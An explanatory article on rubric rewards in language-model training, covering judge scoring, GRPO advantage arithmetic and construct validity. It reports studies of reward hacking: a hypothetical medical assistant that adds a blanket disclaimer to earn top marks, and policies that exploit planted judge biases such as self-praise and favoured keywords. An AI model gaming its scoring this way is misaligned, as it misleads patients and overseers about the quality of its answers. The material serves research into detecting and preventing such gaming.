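# How Rubric Wording and Rating Scales Shape What a Language Model Learns, and How to Test Whether Its Gains Are Real

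## What a rubric reward is, and how its score can rise without the quality

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models have adopted them, first to evaluate what a model writes and then to train it. The model being trained is called the policy. A second language model, called the judge, gives each of the policy's responses a numerical score based on the rubric. This score is the rubric reward, and an algorithm uses it to adjust the policy so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Each item that the judge scores separately is called a criterion.

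Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its own attempts. It works best where a program can do the scoring, by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against tests. No program can check whether advice to a worried patient is sound, and rubric rewards offer a way to score tasks like this. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, report that rubrics were used mainly for evaluation up to 2023 and only later as reward signals. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulate nineteen methods, all but two of them published in 2025 or 2026. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already treats the approach as widely deployed on high-stakes tasks. Shan and Shao also find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical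 reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, four model families from Chinese developers. Such reports often document the practice only in part, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of a given model's behaviour comes from rubric rewards.

### A medical assistant that learns a disclaimer

Suppose a developer wants a medical assistant to be honest about uncertainty. That honesty is the construct, the quality the reward should measure. The developer has a judge rate each answer from 1 to 5. For each point on the scale, the developer writes a short description called a score anchor. The anchor for 5 is "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty".

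The assistant can easily earn that 5 by ending every answer with the same sentence, such as "Medical knowledge is uncertain and I may be wrong, so please consult a doctor." Because this explicitly acknowledges uncertainty, a judge that applies the anchor faithfully has to award full marks. But the same sentence appears under an answer about a herbal remedy with a few small trials behind it and under one about whether antibiotics kill viruses, so it doesn't help a patient tell which answer to trust. The score has risen to the maximum, but honesty has arguably fallen, since the assistant now professes doubt about things that are settled.

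Under the more careful anchors in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2, whereas the same sentence scores 5 on the developer's scale, with no change in the assistant. An answer reaches 3 when it names the source of the uncertainty, for instance that nobody can exclude a diagnosis without a chest X-ray, and 4 when its confidence is proportionate to the evidence. To score 5, it must separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explain where the doubt comes from and, where relevant, propose a next step that would reduce it or explain why nothing can resolve it for now. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters agree when they use these anchors, so the scale describes the construct more fully but is not yet a proven measure of it. They also note that rating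 a single case cannot establish calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker turns out to be right, because that takes many predictions with known outcomes.

The example is hypothetical, but similar behaviour has occurred. Shan and Shao cite Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that trains a model on feedback from written principles. Its developers saw boilerplate language and overly harsh responses when they optimised too hard. Shan and Shao also describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords ("I have ensured safety") without the reasoning behind them, though they present this category as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

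### One round of training

A real training run helps show how a policy would learn to produce the disclaimer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts. Before training, a stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. One prompt describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. Its rubric gives a weight of 5 to applying the dosing formula, 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Items such as showing the calculation have smaller weights, and leaving out the risk of overcorrection has a weight of −1.

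In each training round, the policy receives a prompt and writes 16 responses, which differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. The judge, here GPT-4o-mini, applies the rubric to each response, and the training code converts the results to a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each score with the others in its group and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, making higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then responds to the next prompts.

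The policy can learn to satisfy a rubric without seeing it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the policy was given only the prompt during training, so it could learn about the criteria only through the score. The medical assistant could pick up its habit in the same way. In an early round, perhaps 2 of its 16 answers happen to end with a disclaimer, and the judge gives those two a 5 and the rest a 3. Each update makes disclaimers a little more common, until nearly every answer has one. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part, and no step in the loop checks whether the doubt was warranted.

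### From criteria to a single number

A judge can turn a rubric into a reward in two ways. It can read all the criteria and give the response one overall rating on a short ordered scale, which the machine-learning papers call a Likert rating. Or it can check each criterion separately and leave the arithmetic to a formula. Mahmoud and colleagues use this one, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not:

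$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns points for including what the positively weighted criteria describe and for avoiding the faults that the negatively weighted criteria describe. Dividing the points by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, regardless of the rubric's length. Gunjal and colleagues get much the same effect by phrasing faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving every criterion a positive weight, from 0.3 for optional items to 1.0 for essential ones.

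Three criteria from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which describes a medical model that its developers trained with rubric rewards, will serve for the arithmetic. A user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The response earns 8 points if it explains that the tea may support mood but is not sufficient as a standalone treatment, and 7 if it discusses the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effect. The remaining criterion carries −10 and applies to a response that calls the tea as effective as other antidepressants. Take a response that gives the explanation, skips the trials and makes no false claim:

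$$R = \frac{8\cdot 1 + 7\cdot 0 + 10\cdot(1-0)}{8+7+10} = \frac{18}{25} = 0.72$$

An answer containing only the stock disclaimer would earn neither the 8 points nor the 7, but it would make no false claim, so it would score 10/25, or 0.40, on these criteria. The baseline model in *InfiMed-ORBIT* made the false claim and earned no points on the other criteria, which gives a score of 0. If the rest of the group were answers like the baseline's, the disclaimer would score highest and the update would reinforce it.

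The full rubric for that question has 15 criteria, so real scores would differ. The trained model did well on it. It rejected the demand for a definitive statement, separated limited supportive evidence from treatment claims, and dropped the comparison with antidepressants. The developers picked this one case to illustrate their method, but it fits the idea that a rubric reward can teach specific hedging when the criteria describe that hedging.

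### What it means to measure the construct

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, only a person's answers to test items. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what to investigate before a test is published. That work led to the term construct validity and to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The term refers to whether a test measures what its users intend it to measure. Smith, in *On construct validity*, summarizes the argument that because psychologists infer such entities, validating a measure of one involves testing a theory about it. For the medical assistant, the theory is that an honest assistant expresses more doubt where the evidence is thin than where it is solid. A policy that attaches the same sentence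 to every answer fails this test, even if it receives many 5s.

In *Validity* (1987), Messick later argued that construct validity is the only kind of validity and that it requires multiple lines of evidence. His account, developed further in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994), includes two threats. A measure can miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it can be affected by something irrelevant to it (construct-irrelevant variance). The developer's anchor has both problems, because it doesn't measure whether the doubt fits the question and is affected by the mere presence of a phrase.

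Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it performs on one particular mathematics test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduce benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Rewards need that evidence more than benchmarks do, because a flawed benchmark misleads the people who read it, while a flawed reward also pushes the model, in each round of training, toward whatever behavior it wrongly scores highly. When the training reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stalls or declines, the model is reward hacking.

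### Where the score and the construct part

A score can rise without the quality improving because of the judge, the rubric, or the scoring form. Scoring form here means everything about the scoring that could change without changing what the rubric is meant to measure: the wording, anchors, number of points, order of the criteria, and way scores are combined.

Judges misapply rubrics. For example, a judge may credit a response that merely mentions "studies" when the criterion requires a discussion of trial evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as a judge in training, with the majority verdict of three frontier models on the same medical responses. In 10.3% of verdicts, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 6.8% it rejected one that the panel credited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judge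 errors, finds that rubric judges in general err mostly by accepting. Wrong acceptances are worse for training than wrong rejections, which withhold credit from good responses, because a wrong acceptance rewards a shortcut that the policy can repeat. Policies do not always find these shortcuts, though. In experiments reported in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers deliberately planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

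A better judge would not fix the medical assistant's reward. Even the strictest judge would give the disclaimer a 5 for "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty", because the anchor doesn't require the acknowledgement to be useful to a patient. Rubric content affects trained models as well as scores. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on rubrics that a model wrote with access to reference answers, and another on rubrics written without them. The first scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the second scored 32.0%. Because HealthBench is itself scored by rubric, the difference reflects better coverage of the physicians' criteria, which is close to, but not the same as, better advice. This distinction matters because Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original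 model when they did not.

People often describe this kind of failure as following the letter of a rubric but not its spirit. The two differ only when the rubric leaves out part of the construct. Gunjal and colleagues give the limiting case, a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1 that is met when the response matches the known correct answer. This is the ordinary reward for mathematics problems, and if the developer wants only a correct answer, meeting the criterion is enough. Meeting a medical criterion such as "states the correct maximum daily dose" is likewise enough if the dose is what the developer cares about. A complaint about gaming therefore has to name the part of the construct that the criterion leaves out.

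The scoring form can change a score even when neither of these faults is present. A developer can test this by rewording the scale without changing what it requires, or by extending it from 5 points to 10, and having the judge score the same answer under both versions. If the scores differ after rescaling, the form caused the difference, because neither the answer nor the construct has changed. Shan and Shao note that wording, formatting and output layout can all affect a judge's scores, and they count this sensitivity among the established findings. Those findings concern judges, so testing whether the two versions also produce policies that behave differently requires a training run for each.

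The developer can tell these faults apart by choosing what to hold fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the prompts, responses, rubric and formula the same and replace the training judge with a stronger panel, so any gap in the reward points to the judge. They then compare strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that rate the response as a whole without it, and disagreement between them points to the rubric. Neither comparison isolates the scoring form, because the first keeps the wording and scale the same and the second changes both content and form. To isolate the form, the developer has to keep the judge and the responses the same and change only the wording, the scale, the order or the way the scores combine.

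## How scoring details become training pressure

GRPO only compares each response with the others in its group, so a change in scoring affects what the policy learns only if it changes that comparison. A developer can therefore change every score a judge gives and the policy can still learn the same thing. The formula for the comparison shows which scoring details can matter, and experiments with deliberately biased judges give some idea of how much they matter.

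### What the comparison removes

Call the rewards of the $G$ responses in a group $R_1, \ldots, R_G$. The group-relative advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the square root of the rewards' average squared distance from $\mu$. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes a response more or less probable, and its size determines how strongly.

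Now replace the judge with one that stretches every score by a positive factor $a$ and adds a constant $b$. The group's mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(aR_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The subtraction removes the judge's generosity, and the division removes any stretch in its scale. A judge that adds a point to every answer produces the same update as one that doesn't. The constants can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own group, so a judge that is lenient on cardiology questions and strict on dermatology questions does no harm here. But the generosity must be uniform within each group, and it isn't when some answers already have the top rating and can't go higher.

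A scoring quirk that favours some responses over others is different. Suppose each reward is the sum of a part $Q_i$ that reflects quality and a part $B_i$ that reflects the quirk. Then

$$R_i-\mu = (Q_i-\bar{Q}) + (B_i-\bar{B})$$

where the bars mark group means. The quirk contributes only through $B_i-\bar{B}$, which is zero when every response gets the same bonus. A judge that likes disclaimers therefore puts no pressure on the medical assistant in a group where all the answers have one, or where none do.

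Once every answer ends with the disclaimer, the reward stops reinforcing it, but the judge's preference for disclaimers doesn't discourage it either. If disclaimers are very rare at first, training may never reinforce them, because few groups will contain one. When 1 answer in 100 has a disclaimer, about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one. At 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% do.

### One favoured phrase among four answers

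If four equally good answers score 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the last one got its extra point for a phrase the judge tends to reward, the mean is 4.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −0.58 for the first three answers and +1.73 for the last. Only the phrase separates the scores, so it accounts for the entire update.

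A smaller bonus would not change the advantages. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 4.1 give the same four values, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by three points or by a hundredth of a point.

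The phrase loses influence when the answers also differ in quality. In the groups below, the last answer always contains the phrase and gets one extra point for it.

| True quality | Scores with the bonus | Last answer's advantage without the bonus | With the bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0 | +1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2, 4, 5, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 4 | −0.45 | +0.23 | 0.68 |
| 1, 7, 10, 4 | 1, 7, 10, 5 | −0.45 | −0.23 | 0.22 |

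In the middle row, the phrase still raises a below-average answer above the average, so the update reinforces it. In the bottom row, the answer stays below average and the phrase only reduces the penalty. A one-point quirk therefore affects training most when the judge would otherwise give the answers similar scores. This happens on easy prompts, on prompts too hard for the policy, and probably in the later stages of training, when the policy's answers to a given prompt have become more alike. A rating scale too coarse to separate good answers from better ones creates the same problem by giving them equal scores.

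The bottom row isn't very reassuring, though, because the bonus pushes the phrase in the same direction every time. Quality differences push it up in some groups and down in others, so if the phrase is as common in good answers as in bad ones, those pushes roughly cancel over many prompts.

In a group of equally good answers, the reward is in effect binary, since an answer either has the phrase or lacks it. This makes it possible to borrow a result that Bay and Yearick prove for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ responses earn the reward, the update points from the average unrewarded response towards the average rewarded one, and its size is scaled by

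$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

In the medical example, 2 of 16 answers had a disclaimer, which gives a factor of 0.33. The factor rises to 0.50 when 8 answers have one, falls to 0.24 at 15, and reaches zero at 16. A habit like this should spread faster as it becomes more common, until about half of all answers have it, and then gradually level off. The rating labels make no difference to this. The judge gave the two answers with disclaimers a 5 and the rest a 3, for advantages of about +2.65 and −0.38. Giving the rest a 4 would have produced the same advantages.

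### Leaving out the division

Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation, partly because of how that division affects lopsided groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group split 7 to 1 has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages on prompts that the policy has almost settled. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when rewards are right-or-wrong and only one response in the group is correct, leaving out the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

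Judge scores can lie much closer together than 0 and 1, which makes the inflation worse. For the scores 4, 4, 4 and 4.1, the favoured answer's advantage is 0.075 without the division and 1.73 with it, a 23-fold difference. Dropping the division therefore keeps a small quirk from having a large effect. Without the division, the one-point bonus would raise the last answer's advantage by 0.75 in all three groups in the table. That is small in the bottom group, where quality differences put the best and worst answers 4.5 points from the mean.

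The drawback is that the width of the scale now matters. Doubling every score doubles every advantage. If this happens on all prompts, it acts much like a higher learning rate, and the developer can compensate. But if one prompt's rubric spreads scores more widely than another's, that prompt has more influence on what the policy learns, whether or not anyone intended it.

A third method, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups in which all the rewards are equal, because they provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of 8 on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. When a judge assigns the rewards, a stray preference for a phrase is enough to make them unequal, and the filter then keeps a group that only trains the model to use that phrase.

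Some evidence suggests that dividing by the standard deviation affects finished models as well as individual updates. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines a reward with a bonus for diverse answers and calculates the mix of answers that training should settle on. The division moves that mix by up to 0.19 in probability, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the calculated mix. The shift may differ in size for ordinary rubric scores because, unlike a diversity bonus, they don't depend on the other answers in the group.

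### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

To find out whether many small pushes add up to a changed policy, researchers need training runs in which they know the judge's quirk in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces an environment for this called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). The planted-bias experiments mentioned earlier used this environment. One judge scores each response against the rubric, which gives a clean reward $R_{\text{clean}}$. Another judge looks for a single feature and returns $b=1$ if it is present and $b=0$ if not. The policy trains on

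$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments, a large bonus next to a clean score that runs from 0 to 1. The policy gets only the sum, while the researchers log both parts.

The experiment used four planted biases. The lexical bias favoured particular words, such as "empower", the tone bias favoured warm or blessing-like phrases, the format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure, and the self-praise bias favoured answers that praised themselves. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Each bias was used in one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, making eight settings.

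The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the training reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. Because any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most frequent onset step, and reported the range.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the two rewards stayed close together throughout. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time. That is consistent with the training method, since a group of responses with no example of a feature can't reinforce it, but they did not extend the runs to check.

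| Dataset and bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

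The benchmark column shows how hacking affected performance. For the HealthBench runs, it gives the score on HealthBench itself, where the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean reward alone scored 47.4. For the VerInstruct runs, it gives the score on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, where the corresponding scores were 31.7 and 33.3. All six hacked models scored below the clean-reward model for their dataset. Four also scored below the untrained model, and self-praise lowered scores the most on both datasets. The tone and lexical runs on HealthBench still finished slightly above the untrained model, so a developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have recorded an improvement.

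A general benchmark could have hidden the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored higher than its cleanly trained counterpart (10.5 vs. 8.5). The researchers suspect that the comparing model has some of the same biases the policy had learned to exploit.

### Why some biases take longer to find

CHERRL describes a bias by its discoverability, which is how soon the policy finds it, and its exploitability, which is how fast the behaviour spreads afterwards. It links discoverability to the odds ratio in the table, which is the odds that a successful output has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful output has it. CHERRL measured this ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began, and counted an output as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more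 common in successful outputs.

The advantage formula suggests why this would matter. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, so it tended to appear in poorer answers. If a self-praising answer scores 0.3 lower on the clean reward than its neighbours, the 0.5 bonus puts it only 0.2 ahead, and a gap larger than 0.5 would put it below them. A feature with a ratio near 1 keeps its whole bonus on average. The researchers say that biases entangled with the clean reward are easier to discover, but only two of the six ratios exceed 1, and neither by much. The numbers better fit the more modest reading that the policy was quick to find features the clean reward did not already discourage.

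The pattern rests on six runs. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset step is −0.83. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur about 6% of the time. Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset, which is somewhat more persuasive.

Comparisons between the datasets are less reliable. The researchers repeated two settings, VerInstruct format and HealthBench lexical, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and they report that the relationship held at every bonus size. Their figures for these two settings don't support this. At 0.3, the format feature had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). At 1.0, it again had the higher ratio (0.95 against 0.87) and the later onset (step 262 against step 70). The odds ratio may still help rank the risks within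 one task, but it seems to predict poorly when hacking will start on another.

After onset, most of the shortcuts spread quickly, with their incidence rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, but format on VerInstruct spread more slowly. The researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part format in only 66%. A plausible explanation is that a policy can't exploit a judge's preference faster than it can learn to produce the preferred feature, though this is based on one slow run.

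The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0 moved the onset of the HealthBench lexical shortcut from step 133 to 91 to 70, and the onset of the VerInstruct format shortcut from step 316 to 301 to 262. The earlier onset is partly due to how onset is defined. The gap between the two rewards equals the bonus times the share of outputs that earn it, so the gap reaches a fixed threshold sooner when the bonus is larger.

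As the bonus increased, the lexical shortcut first reached 20% prevalence sooner, at steps 139, 93 and 80. The format shortcut reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, then took about 140 more steps to reach 30% at every bonus size. This is roughly what the advantage formula would predict, since dividing by the standard deviation discards much of the information about the size of the bonus. Developers therefore can't assume that a faint bias is safe.

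It is harder to say how far these results apply to an ordinary judge. The researchers planted the biases, and a planted bias adds the same large bonus whenever its detector finds the feature. A natural bias is likely to be weaker, less consistent and mixed up with others, so the onset steps are a poor guide to when one would appear. The clean reward is also only the score from a judge with no planted bonus, although it came within 0.095 of human scores on average in a check by two of the researchers. The runs do show that a known preference in the scoring, with everything else held fixed, can change what a model learns and make it worse at its task. Knowing the onsets also let the researchers test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs.

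### A preference carried by the order of the scores

In CHERRL, anyone who reads the outputs can see the rewarded feature. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference that readers can't see. Small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, given a preference for one animal through either an instruction ("You love elephants") or fine-tuning. It scored each list by log-likelihood, a measure of the probability it assigned to the text. The policy trained with GRPO in groups of 8 for 80 steps and received only these scores from the judge.

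Training changes a policy in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi paired each run with another that used the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. They then compared how far each policy had shifted towards one animal's name over the other's. They tested 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the starting model broke the rules for the lists too often. In 18 of the remaining 46, the policy moved detectably towards its own judge's animal. Six of those 18 involved lists of numbers, which can't contain an animal's name or any part of it.

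Judges of invented words favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. Reinforcing the favoured words and numbers also nudged the policy's preference between the animals, apparently because the same parameters affect both.

The advantage formula explains how such a faint signal gets through. Call the paired judges $T$ and $E$. Let $\tilde{r}$ be the average of their two scores for a response and $\tilde{\delta}$ half the difference between them, both measured from the group's mean. Half the difference between the two advantages is then

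$$\frac{\hat{A}_T-\hat{A}_E}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tilde{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_T}+\frac{1}{\sigma_E}\right)+\tilde{r}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_T}-\frac{1}{\sigma_E}\right)\right]$$

If the two judges spread their scores equally widely, the second term vanishes and only their disagreement remains. Their shared opinion, mostly about which lists look typical, still drives both runs, but in much the same way. The disagreement was only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect, so someone auditing a judge's average behaviour could easily miss it.

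Kim and Choi tested whether the disagreement caused the transfer by scoring every list with both judges and training on the average alone. In the two combinations they tested, the shift fell from +0.073 to −0.034 and from +0.089 to +0.004, although the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. But doubling the disagreement did not reliably increase the shift.

They also replaced each group's eight scores with fixed, evenly spaced values from −3.5 to +3.5, which keeps only the order of the responses. The transfer still occurred, at +0.060 instead of +0.073 in one combination and +0.095 instead of +0.089 in the other. In both combinations, all eight pairs of runs moved in the judge's direction. The order was clearly enough to produce the transfer, though eight pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the spacing.

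This extends the earlier result about generosity and stretching. Those changes cancel exactly, and here even respacing the scores unevenly left a judge's preference largely intact, because the preference had already affected the order of the answers. Converting scores to ranks does remove a preference that is too small to reorder the answers. In the bottom row of the table of four answers, the favoured phrase raises an answer's score from 4 to 5 without moving it past any other, so ranking would cancel the bonus completely. But when two answers are nearly tied, even a slight preference decides which one ranks higher, and ranking then gives that preference the same weight as a real difference in quality.

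A log-likelihood is much finer-grained than a rubric rating, so a faint preference can easily reorder eight log-likelihoods but might never move an answer from a 3 to a 4 on a 5-point scale. Kim and Choi did not train on rubric ratings, so it is unknown whether a coarse scale would block this kind of transfer. The effects were also small. Among the 18 successful combinations, the relative likelihood of the two names differed by about 7% on average between paired runs. When they sampled actual answers in 12 combinations, the choice of animal appeared to shift in two, but neither shift remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

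When the same method was used with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, transfer appeared at some point during training in 7 of 12 combinations. At the last step, six combinations showed transfer, but in two of those the policy had moved away from the judge's disposition. Where the choices implied by the policy's answers moved towards the judge, the shift was at most one percentage point.

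Transfer seems to depend heavily on the match between judge and policy. When the animal-loving judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations, and they detected none in 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters. Those judges' scores still reflected the preference, but they favoured different lists, and reinforcing those lists did not detectably move the policy towards the animal. Using a judge from another family instead of a copy of the policy may therefore reduce the risk of transfer, at least for preferences this faint. It would not protect against a bonus for a visible phrase, because the policy can learn the phrase from any judge that rewards it.

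## Choosing the rating scale and its score anchors

GRPO only compares responses within a group, so a scoring format affects the policy through the real differences between answers that it preserves and the irrelevant ones it adds. The five main formats have different weaknesses.

| Format | What the judge does | What the policy can exploit | What the score loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | Reads the answer and gives a number, such as 1 to 10 | Whatever the judge associates with quality, such as length or a confident tone | Which strengths and faults led to the number |
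| Rating with described anchors | Matches the answer to a description of each point | The exact behaviour that an anchor names | Differences between answers that fit the same description |
| Rating against a reference answer | Compares the answer with a model answer | Resemblance to the model answer | The merits of answers that take another route or improve on the reference |
| Checklist summed by formula | Marks each criterion yes or no, and code adds the weights | Bare compliance with each item, and any fault that no item covers | How well the answer meets each item and how the parts fit together |
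| Checklist read for one rating | Reads all the criteria and gives one number | The judge's leniency about single items, and its general impressions | Which items the answer met, and the weights the developer intended |

The last format lets a judge overlook an item it has just read. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethics question whose rubric included, as an essential item, that the answer state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole rubric, rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, while a second judge gave it 1.96. A formula would have deducted the item's full weight if the judge had marked the item as unmet.

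Policies trained with this format also gave longer answers. Before training, 4% of the policy's answers reached a cap of 4,000 characters. After training, 43% did with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 97% did with gpt-oss-120b. A length penalty reduced the GPT-4o-mini figure to 0.2% without lowering the benchmark score. There was no matching run with a summed checklist, so the format may not have caused the increase.

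### Four answers in three formats

A made-up checklist for the earlier question about saffron tea for mild depression has eight equally weighted items. Answer A meets all eight. Answer B also meets all eight but adds an invented success rate, which no item covers. Answer C leaves out two details about the trials. Answer D leaves out two safety items, one about interactions with other medicines and one about when to seek urgent help.

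A judge using a plain 5-point scale might give a 5 to A and a 4 to each of the others, because each has one noticeable fault. Suppose the developer adds anchors, so that 4 means "sound but thin on evidence", 3 means "makes an unsupported claim" and 2 means "omits a safety warning". The table shows the scores and, in parentheses, the group-relative advantages.

| Answer | Plain rating | Anchored rating | Checklist |
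|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete | 5 (+1.73) | 5 (+1.34) | 8 of 8 (+1.00) |
| B: complete, with an invented figure | 4 (−0.58) | 3 (−0.45) | 8 of 8 (+1.00) |
| C: thin on evidence | 4 (−0.58) | 4 (+0.45) | 6 of 8 (−1.00) |
| D: no safety warnings | 4 (−0.58) | 2 (−1.34) | 6 of 8 (−1.00) |

The plain rating gives B, C and D the same score, so the policy learns that a missing safety warning is no worse than a missing trial detail. The checklist also ties C with D, though heavier weights on the safety items would separate them. The checklist's tie between A and B is worse, because the update then reinforces an answer with an invented statistic as strongly as the honest one. Reweighting the existing items can't separate A from B, so the checklist needs a new item.

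The anchored scale gives all four different scores, but only because the developer decided beforehand that inventing a figure is worse than leaving out evidence. Swapping the descriptions of 3 and 4 would swap the advantages of B and C. By writing anchors, the developer therefore makes value judgments that a plain scale leaves to the judge. Adding points to the scale without describing them might change nothing, since a judge that gives three 4s out of 5 could just as easily give three 8s out of 10.

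### Ties and ceilings

A tie occurs when two responses in a group receive the same reward. A ceiling is a top score that further improvement can't raise, and it produces ties among the best answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often responses tie when rewards are summed from true/false checklists. Over the first 80 training steps, 26% to 38% of response pairs within groups of eight tied, depending on the policy, judge and subject. In 3% to 8% of groups, all eight responses tied, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

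Ceiling effects can be far more severe. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) took part of its reward from a Qwen2.5-7B judge that scored reasoning against a rubric on a 10-point scale. The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples. If the scores were independent, it would give all eight responses full marks in about 69% of groups. The real share is probably higher because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Training didn't stop, since the total reward also depended on whether the reasoning helped another model solve the problem, but the judge contributed almost nothing to it. A scoring model trained to tell sound reasoning from altered versions of it gave better results.

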